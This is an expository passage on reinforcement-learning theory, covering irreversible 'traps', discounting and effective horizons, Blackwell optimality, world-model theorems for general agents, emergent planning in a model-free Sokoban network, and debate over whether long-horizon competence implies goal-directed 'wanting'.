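# Long-term planning, goal-directed intelligence and irreversible transitions in reinforcement learning

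## Agents, environments and planning horizons

Reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, studies agents that act repeatedly in an environment, receive a numerical reward after each action, and try to collect as much reward as they can over time. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, has argued that understanding long-term planning, which she considers a key part of goal-directed intelligence, requires first understanding traps. A trap is an action that does irreversible long-term damage, so that no later action can recover the rewards the agent could otherwise have collected.

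Traps occur in real situations. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, gives the loss of an arm as an example of an irreversible event, and Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, cites spaceships and surgery as areas where a learner must avoid fatal mistakes. Still, Kosoy's claim is less obvious than it sounds, because a chess program looks many moves ahead and can never take a move back, yet its programmers built it without any theory of traps. Whether this counts against the claim depends on what "planning" and "long-term" mean, so those terms need to be defined first.

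### The agent and its environment

At each time step, the agent takes an action and the environment returns an observation and a reward. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot whose actions are motor movements and data packets. Its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached its goal. The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy is a rule, possibly random, that chooses the next action based on the history. This model treats the agent as separate from the environment, which is accurate for a chess player but, as Leike acknowledges, often false for a machine whose computer is part of the world it acts on.

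Most of the theory uses a simpler kind of environment, the Markov decision process (MDP). *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a reward r(s, a) between 0 and 1 for taking action a in state s, a discount factor γ (explained below), and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. A state might be the position of a self-driving car or the health of a patient. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, regardless of what happened earlier. The range from 0 to 1 is used for convenience, because stretching or shifting a bounded reward scale does not change which policy is best.

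An agent that knows its MDP can choose actions from the current state alone. Some fixed rule of the form "in state s, take action a" is then optimal from every state. An agent that is still learning its MDP also needs its history, because what it saw a hundred steps ago may affect what it should believe now.

The smallest MDP, the multi-armed bandit, has a single state. It models a row of slot machines with unknown payouts, and a great deal of learning theory starts from it. Because there is only one state, the agent cannot get stuck, and a bad pull affects only the reward from that pull. Bandits are therefore of little help in studying irreversible transitions.

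### Value, discounting and the Bellman equation

An agent that runs for ever may collect an infinite total reward, and infinite totals are useless for comparing policies. The usual remedy is discounting. Each further step multiplies the weight of a reward by γ, a number between 0 and 1, and the value of a policy π from state s is the expected weighted sum:

V^π(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … | start in s ]

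One can also read γ as a survival probability. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) describes a process that continues to the next step with probability γ and stops with probability 1−γ, independently of the agent's actions. The expected length of this process, 1/(1−γ) steps, is the effective horizon.

The effective horizon is a rough figure, since discounting has no sharp edge. Hutter prefers to count the steps until half of the total weight lies behind the agent, while Leike lets the reader choose a fraction ε and counts the steps until only ε of the weight remains. For geometric discounting that is the first k with γᵏ ≤ ε. The three measures come out as follows, with ε set at one per cent:

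| γ | Effective horizon 1/(1−γ) | Steps to half the weight | Steps to 99% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 7 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 459 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 4,603 |

Adding a nine to the discount factor γ, such as going from 0.99 to 0.999, makes the horizon about ten times longer on every measure. The first 1/(1−γ) steps carry a little under two thirds of the total weight, so with γ = 0.99, rewards after step 100 still matter, though those after step 500 have little weight.

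When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the discounted sum can be as large as 1/(1−γ), which makes values at different horizons hard to compare. Multiplying by 1−γ gives the normalised value, which lies between 0 and 1. At any γ, a normalised value of 0.7 is equivalent to receiving a reward of 0.7 at every step. From here on, V(s) without a superscript stands for the best normalised value any policy attains from state s.

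The Bellman equation ties these best values together:

V(s) = max over a of [ (1−γ) r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

The sum runs over all states s′. Each action's total is the immediate reward, weighted by 1−γ, plus the average best value of the next state, weighted by γ. The best value from the current state is the largest of these totals. The quantity in square brackets is the action value Q(s, a), the value of taking a once and acting as well as possible afterwards.

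The equation rests on what Richard Bellman called the principle of optimality. Whatever the first decision was, the remaining decisions must be optimal for the resulting state (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026). With two actions available at each of 100 steps, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible action sequences, or about 10³⁰. The principle replaces the search through these sequences with 100 small problems, one for each step.

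The weights also show why long horizons and irreversible choices should be considered together. At γ = 0.999, the immediate reward can change an action's value by at most 0.001, so any large difference in value between two actions must come from the states they lead to.

### Planning and learning

Chen and colleagues use "planning" narrowly, to mean computing the best policy when the transition probabilities and rewards are fully known. One standard method, value iteration, starts with any guess at the values, puts it into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, takes the result as the next guess, and repeats. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Reducing an error of 1 to 0.01 therefore takes at most 44 passes at γ = 0.9 and 4,603 at γ = 0.999, the same counts as in the last column of the table. The number of passes does not depend on the number of states, although the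 work in each pass does. Looking further ahead takes more computation, but in principle it adds no other difficulty.

An agent also has to learn which model of its environment is true. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each hypothesis about the environment. After each observation, it multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the probability that hypothesis gave to the observation, then rescales the results to sum to 1 to get the posterior. Suppose a slot machine pays out with probability 0.8 under one hypothesis and 0.4 under another, and both hypotheses are equally likely at the start. One payout raises the probability of the first hypothesis from 1/2 to 2/3, and a second raises it to 4/5. A hypothesis that starts with probability zero stays at zero whatever the agent observes, so the agent can learn the true model only if its prior gives that model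 a nonzero probability.

Leike proves that, given such a prior, a Bayesian learner's estimate of the value of the policy it is following converges to the true value. There is no comparable guarantee for actions the learner does not take. It receives no evidence about their effects, so it may remain badly wrong about them. The usual remedy is to try those actions, which makes learning riskier than planning because the agent may have to take an action to find out what it does.

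Regret is the value of the best policy for the true environment minus the value that the agent actually obtains. This is a severe standard, since the best policy behaves as if it had known the environment from the first step. Bayesian regret is regret averaged over the prior. Kosoy notes that if the prior is uniform over N hypotheses, a bound on the Bayesian regret also gives a bound for the worst hypothesis, N times as large. Regret is never negative, so nothing in the average can cancel out a large regret on one hypothesis.

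Kosoy's *Computational complexity of RL with traps* discusses whether to define intelligence by diminishing regret or by Bayes-optimality, which means obtaining the highest expected value under the agent's own prior. Bayes-optimality makes sense in any environment, whereas diminishing regret becomes problematic as soon as traps are possible.

### Two ways to lengthen the horizon

Theorists make "long-term" precise in two ways, and results in one form do not always carry over to the other.

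In the first approach, the agent acts for T steps, all rewards count equally, and regret is how much less total reward the agent gets than the best policy would. Some regret is unavoidable while the agent learns, so the usual requirement is that regret grow more slowly than T, which makes regret per step approach zero. Regret of √T meets this requirement because it averages 0.1 per step after 100 steps and 0.001 after a million. Leike calls a class of problems learnable if some algorithm guarantees this slower growth.

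In the second convention, the future is still infinite and γ approaches 1. Vanishing regret here means that normalised regret goes to zero as the effective horizon grows. Kosoy states her results in this form.

Suppose the best policy earns 1 on every step, and a learner earns nothing for its first 50 steps and then acts optimally. Over T steps, its regret per step is 50/T, or 0.5 at T = 100 and 0.05 at T = 1,000. Its normalised discounted regret is 1−γ⁵⁰, or 0.995 at γ = 0.9, 0.395 at γ = 0.99 and 0.049 at γ = 0.999. Both measures shrink toward zero as the horizon lengthens. A learner that always earns 0.9 per step has a regret of 0.1 under both measures, however long the horizon.

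For rewards that alternate 1, 0, 1, 0, the average converges to 1/2, and the normalised discounted value from the start is 1/(1+γ), which also approaches 1/2 as γ approaches 1. Hutter describes a sequence in which alternating runs of ones and zeros keep doubling in length, so the average swings between 1/3 and 2/3 and never converges. In finite MDPs, however, the best normalised value has a limit as γ approaches 1, with or without traps, and Kosoy bases her definitions on that limit.

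Even with a perfect model, an agent can go wrong if it plans under one convention and is judged under the other. If it plans with a fixed γ but is judged by total reward over an ever larger T, its regret can grow in proportion to T because, as Leike points out, the best discounted policy may make a short-sighted trade from which the agent cannot recover.

Taking the limit of optimal policies as the horizon grows can also fail. Hutter imagines an agent that receives nothing until it first takes a certain action, and then receives a single reward of (k−1)/k if it did so at step k. With a lifespan of T steps, the best policy is to wait until step T. As T grows, so does the wait, and the limiting policy waits forever and earns nothing, even though the policy for each finite T is optimal. A theorem about vanishing regret therefore normally concerns a family of policies, each tuned to its own horizon.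 Kosoy says this is true of her own algorithm, whose settings depend on γ.

### A two-state example with a known model

Kosoy gives an example with two states that is small enough to solve by hand. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each step in state 1 and 0 for each step in state 2. In state 1, it can take action a, which keeps it there, or action b, which moves it to state 2. Every action in state 2 keeps the agent there, so it can never return to state 1.

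Suppose the agent knows all this. State 2 is easy: its value satisfies V(2) = (1−γ)·0 + γV(2), and since γ is less than 1, V(2) = 0. For state 1 the two action values are

Q(1, a) = (1−γ) + γV(1)

Q(1, b) = (1−γ) + γ·0 = 1−γ

If a is the better action, V(1) = Q(1, a), which gives V(1) = 1. This is consistent, because 1 is more than 1−γ, the value of b. If b were at least as good, V(1) would be 1−γ and Q(1, a) would be 1−γ², which is larger than 1−γ for any γ above zero, a contradiction. The agent should therefore take a at every horizon. Taking b instead would reduce the normalised value by γ, which is 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 for horizons of 10, 100 and 1,000 steps.

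Value iteration finds the same answer and needs only two steps of lookahead to do so. Both states are initially assigned a value of 0. After the first pass, the two actions tie at 1−γ, because they bring the same immediate reward and the states they lead to are still valued at 0. After the second pass, a is worth 1−γ² and the other action 1−γ, so a is preferred. Later passes refine the values without changing the choice.

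An agent that knows the model can still do badly. If action a in the example also leads to state 2 with probability 0.01, it is still the best action, but the Bellman equation now gives V(1) = (1−γ)/(1−0.99γ), which is about 0.50 at γ = 0.99 and about 0.09 at γ = 0.999. Over a long enough horizon, the agent almost certainly ends in state 2. Its regret is still zero, because no policy could have done better.

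In the original example, the difficulty disappears for a planner that knows the transition table. If the labels are swapped, so that b is the action that stays and a is the one that ruins everything, a planner with the new table takes b, again with zero regret. The chess program is in the same position because it knows the rules. Irreversibility alone does not prevent a planner from acting optimally. Kosoy's claim about traps, if correct, must therefore apply to agents that have to choose between a and b before they know which is which.

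## Does pursuing goals require planning far ahead?

Kosoy's case for studying traps starts from the claim that long-term planning is a key ingredient of goal-directed intelligence. If agents could pursue goals well without looking far ahead, there would be much less reason to develop a theory of traps. A thermostat seems to be a counterexample, since it keeps a room at 20°C without planning. Excluding it as unintelligent requires a definition of intelligence, and existing definitions differ on the role of planning.

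### Definitions with and without planning

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) describes an intelligent agent as a system that builds sophisticated models of the world and uses them to make and carry out plans toward particular goals. Intelligent agents therefore plan by definition. Whether a system that makes no plans could reach the same goals remains open.

The philosopher Michael Bratman, in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), treats planning as only one form of goal-directed agency. A person who decides in March to visit Boston in June has a partial plan. She leaves the flights for later, turns down a June invitation elsewhere, and does not reconsider the trip every morning. Bratman calls beings who organise their conduct this way planning agents, and he allows that other creatures act for purposes without planning. Planning suits humans because they have little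 time to think and need to coordinate with other people and with their own later selves.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter instead score a policy by its results:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all computable environments μ. V(π, μ) is the expected reward that policy π collects in μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes μ. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million. The formula doesn't refer to models or plans, so a policy could score highly either by planning or by looking up answers in an enormous table. AIXI, Hutter's idealised planner, gets the highest score, but no computer can run it. Kosoy objects that the score depends on the programming language used to define K, and that the measure treats reward as something the agent observes, which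 leaves out agents with other kinds of goal.

Her own proposal, the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure (ADAM), aims to quantify how agentic an arbitrary policy is without fixing its goal beforehand. Every policy is perfect for some goal, if only the goal of behaving exactly as it does, so ADAM takes into account how long a description the goal needs. Roughly, a policy scores high when it serves some simply described utility function so well that only long programs could match it. A goal tailored to one policy needs about as long a description as the policy itself, so it does not raise the score. A comment on Kosoy's post raises the objection that explicit optimisation algorithms are themselves short programs, so some very agentic programs may score low. This matters for planning because value iteration, a planning algorithm, takes only a few lines of code.

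*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) lists goal-directedness and long-term planning as separate characteristics that tend to make a system more agentic. If they are separate, we can ask whether pursuing goals requires planning. For this question, goal-directed intelligence has to mean the ability to achieve many different goals in varied circumstances, whether or not the agent plans.

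### The argument and three test cases

Kosoy states the claim without arguing for it at length. A natural way to fill in the argument is this:

1. Goals concern states that lie some distance in the future.
2. Many goals within an agent's reach require steps that pay only later.
3. A fixed set of reactions cannot cover every new sequence of steps that such goals require.
4. So an agent that can pursue goals in general must evaluate long courses of action before it chooses.

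The thermostat's goal is barely in the future, because switching on the heater moves the temperature the right way almost at once. It also needs only two responses, on and off, to everything it can detect. The thermostat doesn't refute the argument, which concerns agents with many goals rather than one. If the heating takes hours to warm up, as some floor heating does, a good controller has to switch it on before the room gets cold.

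A habit can serve a distant goal without any planning at the time of action. Someone who locks the front door whenever she leaves home guards against a burglary that may be years away or may never happen. Locking the door brings her no immediate benefit, yet she doesn't need to think about burglars to do it. She or someone else thought about the risk once, and now leaving home triggers the action. The habit fails in new circumstances, for example when a housemate without a key is still out.

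Even in chess, which fits the premises best, it does not follow from them that pursuing goals requires planning far ahead. Checkmate may be forty moves away, a sacrifice loses material now and brings an advantage much later, and most games soon reach a position neither player has seen before.

An agent can avoid planning far ahead by storing the results of earlier evaluation. If it already has the correct values of all states, the Bellman equation lets it choose optimally at any horizon by comparing its options one step ahead. In Kosoy's two-state example, an agent that has stored V(1) = 1 and V(2) = 0 takes action a without considering anything beyond the next state. Long-run consequences still determine the choice, but the agent does not work them out when it acts.

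The premise about fixed reactions is also false if taken literally, because even the best planner's policy amounts to a table of fixed reactions, with one entry for each history. The obstacle is the size of the table. If an agent needs a separate entry for every order in which it might run its errands, ten errands require about 3.6 million entries and twenty require about 2.4 × 10¹⁸.

An agent running errands doesn't need a separate entry for every possible order of errands. It can keep a list and always go to the next place on it. If every place is reachable from every other and time doesn't matter, this rule is certain to complete any list. Looking ahead becomes useful when time is short, or when one errand can interfere with another, as when the agent spends its last cash at the bakery and then cannot buy a ferry ticket. The need for foresight therefore depends more on how early steps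 affect later ones than on how long the sequence is.

### What a general agent must know about its environment

Another approach is to assume that an agent is competent and ask what it must have learned. W. Ross Ashby and Roger Conant did this in 1970 with the good-regulator theorem, that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) treats the theorem as the classical statement in work on whether competent agents need world models. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) objects that the theorem establishes only that a certain kind of regulator acts deterministically. A regulator that does the same thing in every state would then count as a model.

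*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use "world model" for predictive dynamics models, video generators and learned simulators, among other things. Richens and colleagues use the term specifically for an estimate of the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) with a bound on its error.

The environment is an MDP without rewards. It has finitely many states, at least two actions, and transition probabilities that do not change over time. It is also communicating, meaning the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent fully observes the state and follows a deterministic policy that takes a goal as input.

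A basic goal specifies a set of states or actions and a time: now, at the next step, or eventually. A larger goal can be a sequence of basic goals in a fixed order, or a choice between several such sequences. For example, Richens and colleagues describe a maintenance robot that can either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of basic goals in its longest sequence. Depth differs from the horizon discussed in the previous section, because "eventually reach state s" has depth one even if reaching s takes a thousand steps.

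The competence assumption has two parameters, a maximum goal depth n and a failure rate δ. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1−δ times the highest that any policy could achieve. If δ = 0.2 and the best policy reaches a goal half the time, the agent must reach it at least 40% of the time.

Given these assumptions, an outside observer can work out the transition probabilities from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

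√( 2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ)) )

where P is the true probability. For a transition with P = 1/2 the bound comes out as follows:

| Goal depth n | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

Increasing the depth a hundredfold makes the error about ten times smaller. Even an agent that performs only a tenth as well as possible reveals an accurate model if it maintains that performance at great enough depth. When δ is small and n is large, the error falls faster, roughly as δ/√n + 1/n.

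The observer gets the information by offering the agent a choice between two bets. Both require the agent to go to state s and take action a many times, returning to s after each trial. The agent wins the first bet if the outcome is s′ at most r times, and the second if it is s′ more than r times. Its first action commits it to one of them. Suppose the true probability of s′ is 0.3 and there are ten trials. The chance of at most two successes is 0.38, so at r = 2 an optimal agent bets on more than two. The chance of at most three is 0.65, so at r = 3 it switches to betting on at most three. An optimal agent switches at that point only if the true probability lies between about 0.26 and 0.35. With 100 trials, a switch at r = 30 narrows the range to about 0.296 to 0.306. More trials mean more sub-goals, so greater depth improves the estimate. The proof needs only n goals of this type, although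 the theorem assumes competence at all goals up to the given depth.

The guarantee is weakest for rare transitions, relative to their probability. If P is 0.01, the error bound at depth 51 is 0.02 even for a perfect agent. This is twice the transition's probability, so the guarantee is compatible with an agent that ignores the transition altogether. Reducing the bound to a tenth of that probability takes a depth of almost 20,000.

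Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on increasingly long records of random behaviour and repeated the experiment ten times. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none satisfied the theorem's assumption. The average error of the recovered model still fell roughly as 1/√n, where n was the greatest depth at which the agent's average failure rate stayed low. This suggests that the method can work even when the theorem's assumption fails, at least in small environments.

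The theorem does not cover purely myopic agents. Richens and colleagues consider an agent that is optimal for every goal it must achieve immediately after its first action, and they prove that its choices place no useful bound on the transition probabilities. Such an agent only has to know which action is more likely to succeed, so it makes the same choice whether the two actions' chances of success are 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.6 and 0.5. Choices about goals with several sub-goals reveal the probabilities themselves, because the agent has to compare what happens over repeated trials.

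### Containing a model and planning with it

Richens and colleagues conclude that any general agent must learn a world model. They add that the theorem shows only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it for planning or anything else. A giant table with the right entry for every goal would meet the theorem's assumptions, and an observer could extract a model from it in the same way.

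*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) gives another reason not to infer long-range planning from the result. It extends the theorem to agents that randomise and to environments that the agent sees only in part. Randomising agents need a failure rate below one half, since an agent could otherwise choose between the two bets by flipping a coin, which would reveal nothing. The paper also shows that goals with only two alternatives suffice, with an error that falls as (log n)/n. Cifuentes points out in the proof that an agent can place the right bet and then move entirely at random, because in a communicating environment it will eventually return to s, and the goals set no deadline. Only the first choice requires reasoning, so an agent can reach a goal of depth 1,000 without a plan 1,000 steps long. Cifuentes adds that his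 result for partly visible environments might be false if agents were penalised for taking time.

Real agents are also unlikely to be equally competent everywhere. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that an imperfect agent whose choices depend only on the current state and the goal cannot keep any fixed failure rate below 1 at all depths. Such an agent does not remember which sub-goals it has completed, so the proof may not apply to agents that do. Lu and colleagues then test an agent's knowledge of each transition separately. For a transition with probability 1/2, at depth 50 and a failure rate of 0.05, their bound on the error is about 0.025, compared with 0.10 from Richens and colleagues' formula. But the test takes the true probability as an input, so it can confirm that an agent knows a transition but cannot discover the transition from behaviour. The test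 is meant for tasks such as online purchases, where success depends on a few steps like logging in or submitting a form. An agent needs an accurate model of those steps but can be quite wrong about the rest.

The most important assumption for Kosoy's claim is that the environment is communicating, which rules out traps. The bets require the agent to return to s repeatedly, which it could never do from a state like Kosoy's state 2. Richens and colleagues suggest in passing that a risk of death might have forced animals to solve such tasks without repeated attempts, and so to acquire world models. That may well be true, but the theorem does not cover an environment in which animals can die, because such an environment is not communicating.

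### Goals without a model: the case of Sokoban

The claim that agents need a model to pursue goals looks doubtful if they can learn to reach their goals without one. Rodney Brooks argued in his 1991 essay *Intelligence without representation* that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can come from direct loops between perception and action. Many successful reinforcement learning systems are model-free, meaning that they learn which actions work without a separate component that predicts the next state. Richens and colleagues grant that model-free agents now generalise across a wide range of tasks.

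However, "model-free" describes how engineers build and train a system, and training may produce something they did not put in. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for planning inside a model-free network that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 × 8 grid with walls, and a careless push can make the level unsolvable. They count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by the result when it acts. This definition does not require an explicit world model.

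The network has three layers, each holding 32 numbers for every square of the board, and performs three rounds of internal computation for each move. Bush and colleagues trained it on 250 million moves, then tested whether they could use those numbers to predict the direction from which the player will next step onto a given square, if it ever will, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off that square. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of the numbers. A probe that saw only one square's 32 numbers predicted both directions far better than a probe that saw the raw board. The single-square probe had only 160 parameters, so it could hardly have worked out the future moves by itself.

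The predictions, plotted over the whole board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at the same time over successive rounds of computation, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some levels the network first traced a route that looked plausible but was impossible, then replaced it. The researchers also made the player stand still for five moves before starting, which allowed fifteen extra rounds of computation. The predicted routes then more closely matched what the player went on to do.

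The routes that probes can read from the network might still have no influence on its behaviour. To test this, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one, 200 for the player's path and 200 for a box's path. By default the network takes the short route. They added the probes' learned directions to its internal numbers to mark the short route as unused and point toward the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful if the network then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with random probes.

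| Layer | Player's path, trained probe | Player's path, random probe | Box's path, trained probe | Box's path, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results varied widely between random probes, but the gap is large, especially in the third layer. Bush and colleagues also examined the network every million moves during early training and found that it began to benefit reliably from extra thinking time only once the routes had become readable.

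This is good evidence that the routes guide the player's moves. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker, because it is mostly examples of the network replacing a bad route with a better one. The network's layout also helps, because each square has its own place in every layer. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a differently built network and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment. So a model-free agent's success doesn't prove that goals don't require planning, because the agent may have learned to plan. The Sokoban study also doesn't show that every successful model-free agent has done so.

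### Long tasks and "wanting"

Nate Soares (2023), an AI alignment researcher, argues for a link in the other direction, from success at long tasks to having goals. In November 2023, AI systems still did badly at tasks like large engineering projects, and *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* claimed that this weakness and the systems' apparent lack of desires were more or less the same fact.

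He defines "wanting" by behaviour. A system wants an outcome if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle, whatever goes on inside it. Nobody thinks a blender wants to blend apples, but people would have reason to say so if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. A chess program already wants checkmate in this limited sense, because it reaches checkmate however its opponent moves.

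Soares argues that long projects in a large world keep running into surprises. A system that turned to a new target at every obstacle would seldom finish anything, so one that does finish must keep returning to the same target. He regards this as a matter of degree and calls the point almost tautological. He adds that the target need not be the one the designers had in mind. For example, human desires for food and friendship served reproduction well until humans invented birth control.

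Persistence alone doesn't require planning, though. A thermostat returns a room to 20°C after a cold night or an open window using only feedback. Soares's argument involves planning because the crawling blender can overcome a wider range of obstacles, and it is hard to see how anything could do that without working out what to do about obstacles it had never met.

Soares's critics mostly object to how strongly he links success at long-horizon tasks to wanting things. In the discussion under his post, one commenter denied that such success implies wants. Another replied that suitably prompted language models already want things, and that wanting is a spectrum. Soares's example of a long task, writing a book series with plenty of foreshadowing, is disputable because an author can decide on the ending, write it down, and consult the note while planting hints. Suppose a person keeps asking a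 language model how to get around the latest obstacle to her project. The model may give excellent advice every time while only she keeps the goal in mind. One can answer that the person and the model together still pursue the goal persistently, but this preserves the link only for the combined system and gives up the inference that the model has goals of its own.

A later review of the post agrees that the link between long tasks and goals is important, though familiar, but disputes what follows from it. For example, an AI could pursue a distant goal while also wanting to act with integrity, and could put integrity first when the two conflict. This objection is more about how dangerous such systems are than about whether long tasks and goals go together.

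*Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025) provides a little data on this link. It describes simple tests of traits such as persistence and adaptability in AI agents. Scores on one adaptability test correlated at 0.95 with results on SWE-bench, a set of software-repair tasks. The finding is preliminary, and more capable systems would tend to score higher on both anyway.

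### In what sense planning is a prerequisite

Planning is logically necessary for pursuing goals only under definitions that include planning, such as Kosoy's description of an intelligent agent. If the definition depends only on results, the thermostat, the stored values and the giant table are all counterexamples, and no further evidence about real agents could change that.

The practical case for planning ahead is much stronger. An agent with limited memory and many possible goals cannot store an answer for every combination of steps. If training has not worked out the consequences of a new combination, the agent must do so when it acts. The theorem of Richens and colleagues supports part of this argument, since it shows that a broadly competent agent's policy must contain the information a planner would use. The Sokoban network shows that training for results can also produce a planner.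 Neither result shows that every capable agent looks far ahead when it chooses an action, and the inference that an agent plans with the model it contains still depends on the alternatives to planning being implausibly large.

How much planning an agent needs depends on its situation, and calling planning a "key ingredient" seems about right if that doesn't mean "always indispensable". The errand-runner with unlimited time needs almost none. With a ferry to catch, it needs some, although the difficulty of predicting the world limits how far ahead it is worth looking. If a wrong step only wastes time, the agent can notice the mistake, turn back and store a better reaction for next time. If the step cannot be undone, the agent may not get another chance, so it must have considered the consequences beforehand or inherited a reaction from someone who did.

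## How far ahead an agent should plan

Even an agent that considers the consequences of an irreversible step must decide how much of the future to count. Suppose the owner of a forest can cut it down or keep it. Cutting brings a reward of 1 and leaves bare ground that never yields anything again. Keeping it brings 0.05 per step from fruit. Cutting at once has a normalised value of 1−γ, where γ is the discount factor, while keeping the forest forever is worth 0.05 whatever the value of γ. The two values are equal at γ = 0.95, an effective horizon of 20 steps. Cutting is the better choice at γ = 0.9, where it is worth 0.10, but not at γ = 0.99, where it is worth only 0.01.

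An owner with γ = 0.9 cuts down the forest because she gives little weight to fruit that comes after the first few dozen steps, not because she has misjudged the forest. But if her γ is arbitrary, so is her decision to cut, and theorists have looked for a standard that does not depend on γ.

### Policies that stay optimal

A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor γ sufficiently close to 1. In the forest example, that policy is never to cut. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every finite MDP has such a policy, and *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) outlines the proof. For a fixed policy, the Bellman equations are linear, and solving them gives the policy's value as a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' values is also such a ratio, so unless the policies are equally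 good at every γ, their values cross at only finitely many points. A finite MDP has finitely many policies that assign one fixed action to each state, so there is a last crossing below γ = 1, after which the ranking of these policies stays the same.

In the forest example, the last discount factor at which the two policies tie is 0.95. A planner that uses exactly that value may return either policy, although only one is Blackwell-optimal. Grand-Clément and Petrik therefore define the Blackwell discount factor as a value above which every optimal policy is Blackwell-optimal. They show that it exists in every finite MDP and give an upper bound on it when the rewards and probabilities are rational numbers.

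A more familiar way to avoid choosing γ is to maximise the average reward per step over an infinite run. Every Blackwell-optimal policy does this, but some policies that do this are not Blackwell-optimal. Suppose an agent can go straight to a place that gives a reward of 0.5 per step for ever, or first take a detour of 1,000 steps with no reward. Both policies have an average reward of 0.5, because a finite number of steps doesn't affect the average over an infinite run. Their normalised values are 0.5 for the direct route and 0.5γ¹⁰⁰⁰ for the detour, which is 0.18 at γ = 0.999. The detour is worse at every γ between 0 and 1, so only the direct route is Blackwell-optimal.

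When mistakes are permanent, a tiny change in policy can also cause a large change in average reward. If the owner cuts the forest with probability one in a million at each step, she will almost surely cut it eventually, so her average reward is zero, compared with 0.05 if she never cuts it. At γ = 0.999, the two policies differ by less than 0.0001 in normalised value.

Blackwell optimality ranks methods first by their long-run result and then, among ties, by how soon they achieve it. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this property to shorten a language model's reasoning without reducing its accuracy. Suppose one method succeeds 90% of the time after one step, another always succeeds after five, and a third always succeeds after ten. If success gives a reward of 1, their discounted values are 0.9γ, γ⁵ and γ¹⁰. The one-step method is best up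 to γ ≈ 0.974, and the five-step method is best above that. The ten-step method is never best, although it succeeds as often as the five-step one.

Setting γ as close to 1 as possible is a risky way to find such a policy. At γ = 1−10⁻⁹, the direct route and the detour differ by about 0.0000005 in value, so a program accurate to five decimal places would treat them as tied. For this reason, *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) recommends a γ above the Blackwell threshold but not too close to 1.

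A learner has a harder problem because the threshold depends on the environment. If the forest yields y per step, the threshold is 1−y, so an owner who does not know the yield does not know how far ahead to plan. Kosoy therefore assumes that γ exceeds the threshold for every hypothesis the agent considers. If the agent considers yields of 0.05 and 0.001, γ has to be above 0.999.

Data may not be enough to identify a Blackwell-optimal policy. *Towards Blackwell Optimality* (2025) cites a result by Boone and Gaujal for MDPs with deterministic transitions. One necessary condition for identifying such a policy from data is that each policy with the best average reward ends up in a single recurring set of states, wherever it starts. The forest fails this condition because an owner who never cuts stays in whichever state she starts in, forest or bare ground.

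### When a longer horizon hurts

If an agent has a perfect model, the only benefit of planning over a shorter horizon than the one used to evaluate its policy is saving computation. *On Structural Properties of MDPs That Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* examines which features of an MDP keep the loss from a shorter horizon small. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) showed in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that a shorter horizon can also produce a better policy when the agent has estimated its model from data.

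They consider a planner that knows the rewards and has observed n outcomes of each action in each state. It plans with a discount factor γ, but its performance counts at a larger one, γ_eval. Write H = 1/(1−γ) for the planning horizon and H_eval for the horizon that counts. With rewards between 0 and 1, their bound on the loss becomes

loss ≤ (H_eval − H) + 2H² √( ln(2·S·A·Π/δ) / (2n) )

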